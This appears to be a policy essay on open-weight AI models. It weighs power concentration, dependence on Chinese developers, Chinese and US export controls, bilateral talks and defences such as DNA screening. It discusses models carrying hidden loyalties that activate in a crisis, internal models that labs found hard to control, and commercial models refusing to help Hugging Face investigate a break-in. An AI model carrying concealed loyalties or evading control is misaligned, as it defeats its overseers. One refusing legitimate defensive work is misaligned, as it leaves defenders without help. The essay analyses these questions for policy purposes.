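These figures measure popularity better than power. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, far more than a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop but are far too weak to counterbalance a leading AI company.

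The Chinese lead in downloads is less clear among large models. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with those of models of similar size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times as many downloads as expected, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had fewer than expected. DeepSeek's large models do better in OpenRouter's figures, but OpenRouter's customers use a hosted service, and the host can cut off their access.

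### Who gains relative power

A hospital or a small country that downloads a good model can do things it couldn't do before. But in a struggle for power, relative strength is what matters, and that depends on chips as well as models.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that an organisation's AI power equals its number of chips times the usefulness of its model. A company with a million chips and a model ten times as useful as anyone else's then has 10,000 times the AI power of a rival with 1,000 chips. If someone publishes an equally good model, the rival can use it, but the company still has 1,000 times as much AI power. Most citizens have no suitable chips, and those who rent them depend on a cloud company.

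The calculation is too pessimistic where defence takes less computing power than attack. A newspaper might need only a modest model to search leaked documents for evidence of a plot, and a ministry could use one to check its own software for flaws. But the calculation is too optimistic in treating the open model as equal to the closed one, because open models trail the best public models by months and the best private models by longer.

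In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The improvement was noticeable but smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. By November, the gap between internal and public models had apparently widened. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests.

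A lead of several months may not matter much to a business choosing a supplier, but it could be long enough for a coup, which can succeed in days. If the strongest models also speed up AI research, the company that has them could extend its lead. Open weights can't prevent this, because outsiders can't download a model that its developer keeps secret. Davidson and his colleagues propose more direct protections, including auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the strongest systems.

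### Dependence on Chinese companies

Organisations that switch from American services to Chinese open models still depend on a supplier for improvements. Chinese models were the basis of 1.2% of new South Korean models in 2023 and 49.3% in the first eight months of 2026. Nearly all of these used Qwen. Worldwide, Qwen was the basis of 69% of the new derivative models that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026.

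Alibaba can't take back downloaded copies of Qwen, but it can stop publishing new versions. An existing copy would still translate documents as well as before, but within a year it might be inadequate for defending a network against attackers with newer models. The protection that open weights give against withdrawal therefore weakens over time, especially for uses where the technology advances quickly.

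A developer also influences its users through choices they can't see. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that when a company publishes weights without the training data and code, its decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, so a few companies' choices spread widely.

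Political censorship is the clearest example. People with the weights can undo much of it by fine-tuning, as Casademunt and colleagues showed with Qwen3. But they have to notice it first, and a company adapting Qwen for customer support has little reason to ask the model about the Tiananmen protests.

The censorship shows that Chinese developers build some of the state's preferences into weights they give away. This is only weak evidence that they would also build in a hidden loyalty that becomes active in a crisis. Censored subjects are easy to test for, but nobody knows what would trigger a hidden loyalty.

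Even so, depending on both American and Chinese suppliers is safer than depending on either alone. The two governments are rivals, so they are unlikely to both cut off the same customer, and a country that can switch suppliers has more bargaining power. Countries could lose that advantage if Chinese models became so dominant that other developers stopped publishing their own.

### Whether the companies will keep publishing

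Open release suits a company that is behind. It attracts developers and undercuts the leader's prices, and the company can still earn money from hosting, agent services and customisation, as People's Daily notes. A company with the best model would give away its main advantage by doing the same. Alibaba did not publish the weights of a top-tier "Max" model until August 2026.

Safety rules might also lead DeepSeek to withhold a model that could break a monopoly. Its December policy, if it still applies, is strictest for models that match the leading closed ones.

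If one Chinese company took the lead and stopped releasing its model weights, its competitors would still have reasons to release theirs. Open models would then trail a closed Chinese model instead of a closed American one.

### Misuse against seizure of power

To stop dangerous models from spreading, a government would have to decide who may train, publish and use strong AI. The officials and companies it exempted would have abilities that everyone else lacked. But if the rules were loose enough for every country to have a model near the frontier, a future group like Aum Shinrikyo would be able to get the same model.

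Suppose that a release raises the chance of a catastrophic attack by *a* and lowers the chance of a catastrophic seizure of power by *c*. If *H*ₐ and *H*꜀ are the harms from the two events, the release reduces the total expected harm from them only if

*c* × *H*꜀ > *a* × *H*ₐ.

The invented release described earlier added 0.009 expected catastrophes, or roughly 0.9 percentage points of risk. If a seizure of power were as harmful as an attack, the release would have to make a seizure less likely by the same amount to offset that risk. If the chance of a seizure was 5% to begin with, the release would have to prevent almost a fifth of seizures. If a lasting global dictatorship would be ten times as bad as a pandemic, the release would have to prevent only about 2% of seizures.

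Nobody knows these numbers, but the argument about marginal risk applies to both sides of the inequality. Developers often defend a release by arguing that attackers already have open models almost as good. If so, citizens and small countries have them too, and the release does little to spread power. Both the risk and the spread of power come mainly from the whole series of releases.

The conflict is also milder in biology than in hacking. A country needs AI that can program, analyse and administer to stay independent, but it hardly ever needs a freely downloadable model that can help with dangerous pathogens. Developers could leave that knowledge out of open models with little effect on the balance of power. But removing hacking skill would weaken the defenders whom openness is supposed to strengthen.

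### Resilience, defensive technology and shared access

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call on governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In a later essay for the institute, they argue that serious enforcement of nonproliferation would require licences for models and limits on both open weights and APIs, and that governments would keep demanding more control as AI improved. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that restrictions make shocks more sudden when they eventually fail, whereas people who have lived with gradually improving attack tools have had a chance to adapt.

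Kapoor and Narayanan take their precedents from computing. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Automated tools that find software flaws have been free for years and have helped defenders a great deal. These cases are less reassuring about biology, where a single attack could be the sudden shock and a vaccine takes many months. They propose measures for biology, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not AI was involved. But they concede that governments have neglected resilience so far. A country that accepts open models without building the defences is left exposed to their misuse.

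In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls for faster development of technologies that favour defence and that no central authority controls. He also proposes legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI and a global "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware, according to Coinlive. Chips would need regular approval from several international bodies, and each approval would cover every chip at once so that nobody could exempt their own. This is an ingenious answer to the worry that a pause would concentrate power, but it wouldn't stop a small group from running a published model on a few chips, and courts can't easily hold an anonymous downloader liable.

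In a later essay, Buterin calls for governments to "mandate more diffusion" by forcing companies to share technology, according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. A mandate to share interfaces and data could weaken monopolies without arming attackers, but a mandate to share the weights of the strongest models would remove the months defenders now have to prepare.

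Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness decentralises control and has usually done more good than harm. But they argue that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should pursue the benefits of openness by other means, such as giving selected outsiders access and involving the public in decisions about AI.

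Defenders of open weights can reply that a company or government can end such arrangements at any time, and that a group planning to seize power would end them first. The order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's customers within a day. Legal rights of access, held by several independent institutions, would be harder to cancel than a company's voluntary programme, but they would still depend on courts that the group hadn't captured. Published weights avoid this problem, but they would probably be months behind the model the group was using.

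## Who could restrain Chinese open releases

Only Chinese developers and the Chinese government can keep a Chinese model's weights from the public. Both have started to review releases more closely, but developers have kept releasing the strongest models. The US government can slow Chinese training and limit the use of Chinese models in the United States, but it can't stop an attacker abroad from downloading one. Better defences work even if no one restricts releases, though some take years to build.

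### Why the companies publish

Chinese companies publish weights mainly because it helps them compete. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, until the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its managers' minds. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in a 2025 interview that a company can become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Li added that many Americans won't accept a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to enter the American market. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite the interview as evidence that the companies would want to publish even without encouragement from Beijing.

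A shortage of chips also pushes Chinese companies toward open releases. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. A company with few chips struggles to serve its users while it trains its next model, as the China scholar Graham Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the model on their own chips. Open release also brings publicity that attracts investors and staff, and low prices that put pressure on American rivals.

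The need for revenue gives Chinese companies a reason to keep their models closed. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* cited new models that Alibaba and Z.ai offered only as hosted services, and argued that Chinese companies could no longer afford to give their best work away. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The forecast did not hold that summer, when Alibaba openly released a top-tier model for the first time. But the commercial pressure remains, and ByteDance still keeps its main models closed. This pressure is an unreliable safeguard, because a company would close its most profitable models, which may not be its most dangerous.

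Scarce chips could also limit safety testing, although basic tests are cheap. Ten runs of UK AISI's simulated network attack, at 100 million tokens each, would cost about $220 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices. Retraining a model to see what an attacker could make it do costs far more. When OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with at least $1 million worth of computing. At the $2 per chip hour that DeepSeek used to estimate the cost of training V3, $1 million buys 500,000 chip hours, or about ten days on all 2,048 chips that trained the model. A company that can't serve all its customers will be reluctant to use that much computing on a test that might delay its product. A chip shortage is therefore a plausible reason to skip these worst-case tests, but not a good reason to publish no safety results at all.

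### What followed the GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai has shown that a Chinese developer will hold back weights for safety reasons, at least briefly. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and postponed the public release by two weeks. The model card explains that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than expected, most of all in the later stages of an attack, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai's own figures bear this out:

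| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (building browser attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (writing exploits, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 |

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. It had used the two weeks for an additional safety assessment, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

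That condition covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security staff and usually know who their customers are. It doesn't cover small hosts, which may ask customers fewer questions, or people who run the model privately. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would use or modify the published model.

The model was also still dangerous when it became public after the delay. Researchers at Anthropic later found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. The two weeks may have let Z.ai's partners fix some flaws before the release, but most organisations had no access to the model and could not use the time. A longer period of restricted access that included more defenders would have helped more, but it would also have put Z.ai at a greater disadvantage, because rivals release new models every few weeks.

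### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government could stop these releases, by law or by quieter means. Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. That inference is fair for those models, but it doesn't show how much risk officials would tolerate.

Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 supports both sides of the argument. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees. Xi's next point was about risk awareness, security and controllability, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before anyone was publishing large language models. Webster thinks Beijing wants both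 openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

Webster also thinks dissidents' use of open models is unlikely to change officials' minds, because anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China has to get through identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests more likely to change them. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that Beijing might find open models too dangerous to release once their cyber and biological risks approached those of Anthropic's Mythos.

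If so, Beijing's willingness to restrict a model depends heavily on where the damage falls. Most of the AI-assisted attacks that security agencies and companies described in autumn 2026 hit other countries, and Chinese state-aligned groups carried out some of them. Beijing has less reason to restrict a model over such attacks. A pandemic would reach China too, so Beijing has a much stronger interest in keeping dangerous biological abilities out of published weights.

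Open weights also serve Beijing's own idea of security. China's government, banks and armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because few people have the computing power to threaten China with such large models. But hosting companies sell access to the same models by the token, so people can use them without having that computing power themselves.

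Official guidance expresses more concern than this, but it isn't binding. Two bodies under China's internet regulator issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, with help from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. It warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its only proposed remedy is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this remedy unsatisfying.

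It also recommends excluding sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data, a protection that stays with the model when people download it. Another recommendation is to build "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for emergencies. These work on a company's own servers, but nobody can use them to switch off copies that other people are running.

Some Chinese scholars want firmer rules. In May 2026, at a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed sorting models into three tiers. Developers would register basic models, put frontier models through a security assessment and export controls, and in principle not publish the most sensitive ones. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed banning the publication of any model whose weights could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. Neither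 proposal had become law by August, according to Cheung and Wang.

### Whether China's export controls reach published weights

In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed export limits with leading AI companies, possibly including licences for open-weight models, according to a summary of Reuters' reporting by RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. On 16 October the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies as part of a wider revision of its export catalogue. The controls would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the controls would also restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

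These proposals sound as if they would end the open release of models such as Kimi K3, but the exemptions point the other way. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained how the rules would treat each route abroad:

| How the technology leaves China | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The public already has it through an open release or a paper | Not controlled |
| Foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, app or website | Not controlled |
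| A company publishes AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the company files |
| A company installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A company installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary export licence |

Under these rules, a company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, but would get a licence almost immediately to publish the same weights for everyone. The rules make more sense as a way to protect valuable technology and track where it goes than as a way to keep dangerous models from criminals.

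The ban on malware technology might still matter, because Chinese law lets companies get a licence to export restricted technology but not banned technology. If officials decided that a general-purpose model counted as a malware generator, they could presumably stop its release. The spokesperson described the danger as malware that AI creates by itself and that attackers could use against critical infrastructure, but did not explain how the ban would apply to a general model that can also write malware. The size limit is a poor substitute for such a judgement, because it would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot trained to be worse at hacking, but not GLM-5.3, a smaller model that Z.ai trained to find flaws.

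The proposals were open for comment until 15 November. In the meantime, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) required companies to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences for use abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that an account linked to state television had assured AI companies that they could continue business as usual. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, although the model has well over 2 trillion parameters.

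So far, the controls have not kept a leading model from the public, but they give Beijing a register of what leaves the country and a legal mechanism that it could tighten later. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of models, although it isn't doing so.

### Washington's options

The United States has no comparable control over Chinese weights. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. It withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. By July 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, discussion in Washington had shifted to banning open models by country of origin or requiring labels showing their origin.

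One ban on use already exists. Shortly before an internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, contrasted the order with Microsoft's decision to offer R1 to its cloud customers. Such an order can protect agencies from hidden flaws, data leaks and dependence on a Chinese supplier, but it isn't designed to keep attackers from getting the model.

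Even a complete American ban on Chinese open-weight models would do little to stop attackers. A criminal outside the United States could download the weights from a site in another country, run them there and attack an American hospital over the internet. The hospital and its suppliers would have to obey the ban, but the criminal is already breaking American law. In the formula for expected catastrophes, a ban lowers *N*, the number of people with access, mainly by removing those who obey the law. That raises *q*, the share of the remaining users who would attack, so the number of attackers, *N* × *q*, hardly changes.

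A ban would also take the models away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after commercial American models refused to help. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar argument about limits on American developers. He told Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that once capable models are freely available, such limits are unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable abilities.

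Rules for hosting companies would accomplish more than a ban on users. Washington could require American hosts to verify their customers' identities, filter dangerous requests and report abuse. Attackers would then have to find a foreign host or get their own chips, which takes money and skill. Allied countries could adopt the same rules, leaving attackers fewer convenient hosts. A well-funded group would still be able to evade these rules, as would anyone content with a model small enough to run on a gaming computer.

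Washington can also try to slow the training of the next models. Its chip controls probably account for part of the Chinese lag. In January 2026 it relaxed them by starting to review exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). After the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies that distil American models, according to the research firm Trivium China. Sanctions could hurt a company's sales and its access to suppliers, but they couldn't recall models it had already released.

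Such pressure may have side effects. An essay in Lawfare argues that tighter export controls make Chinese companies more dependent on state resources, which gives them more reason to follow the government's priorities. Chip shortages are also one reason companies publish weights. The controls may therefore delay each new level of ability by some months while making companies more likely to publish the models that reach it. The delay is still worthwhile for a danger that defenders can fix within months. It is less worthwhile in biology, where defences take years and a closed model with safeguards would be much safer than an open one.

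### The talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between China and the United States could achieve things that neither can do alone, because neither government can control the other's developers. Xi and Donald Trump met in Washington in September 2026, and their governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Associated Press saw no major breakthroughs at the summit, but some experts considered the steps important because they could keep problems from escalating (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

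ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese accounts of the deal, which nearly match. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither passage mentions open weights or commits a developer to do anything before a release.

The next exchange was due in November. Bessent wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of 17 November had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

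The right stage to focus on for open weights is before release. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing suits closed models better, because Beijing can't switch off downloaded copies after a call. The channel could still carry useful warnings, for example that a new model can break into a common type of router, but these would help most before the release.

The governments could start by giving each other's testers early access to models. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only days before Moonshot published it. If Chinese developers regularly gave these testers a month, defenders could prepare for what the tests revealed, and Beijing would not have to give up open release. Beijing might still refuse, because a test that finds software flaws also gives American agencies material for attacks. An agreement on biology would be easier. Both countries would suffer in a pandemic, the official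 Chinese framework already recommends removing weapons-related training data, and developers lose little by removing it.

### Strengthening defences instead

If nobody restrains the releases, governments can still use the months before open models catch up to make the new abilities less harmful. The advantage of this approach over every other option is that a country can adopt it without Chinese cooperation and it also works against closed models, stolen models and attackers who use no AI.

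Defending against hacking is mostly ordinary maintenance. The British cyber agency found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the recent AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Governments can set deadlines for public agencies to install security fixes, pay hospitals and water companies to replace equipment that no longer receives them, and fund the volunteers who maintain widely used free software. They can also give those volunteers early access to the strongest models. Finding flaws is no longer the slow part, so spending on installing fixes will probably prevent more harm than spending on finding more flaws.

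In biology, one of the most promising measures is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Anyone building a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, and most people would have to order it from a company. To screen an order, the company compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

In the earlier invented example of a biological attack, a model that supplied all the missing knowledge doubled a novice's chance of success from 0.05% to 0.1%. Screening that halved the chance of getting the materials would bring it back to 0.05%. If the next model then doubled the chance of success in the laboratory, screening would again have to halve the chance of getting the materials to keep the overall chance at 0.05%.

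The protection from screening DNA synthesis orders depends on how many suppliers do it. If 90% of suppliers screen their orders and an attacker tries five suppliers at random, the chance that at least one doesn't screen is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen needs only one order. Voluntary screening by responsible companies therefore leaves a large gap, and even a strict law in one country doesn't cover foreign suppliers. China has a large DNA synthesis industry, so the talks with Washington could usefully cover a shared screening standard. Such a standard would also be easier to verify than a promise about model weights, because inspectors could place test orders. Screening would be less effective against an expert who can get a pathogen in some other way.

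The value of restraint depends on how fast these defences can improve. A delay of a few weeks can help a software company that is ready to fix its flaws, but does little for a hospital with old equipment or for people waiting for a vaccine. Governments therefore have the strongest case in biology for insisting that developers leave dangerous knowledge out of published models, in addition to screening DNA orders.
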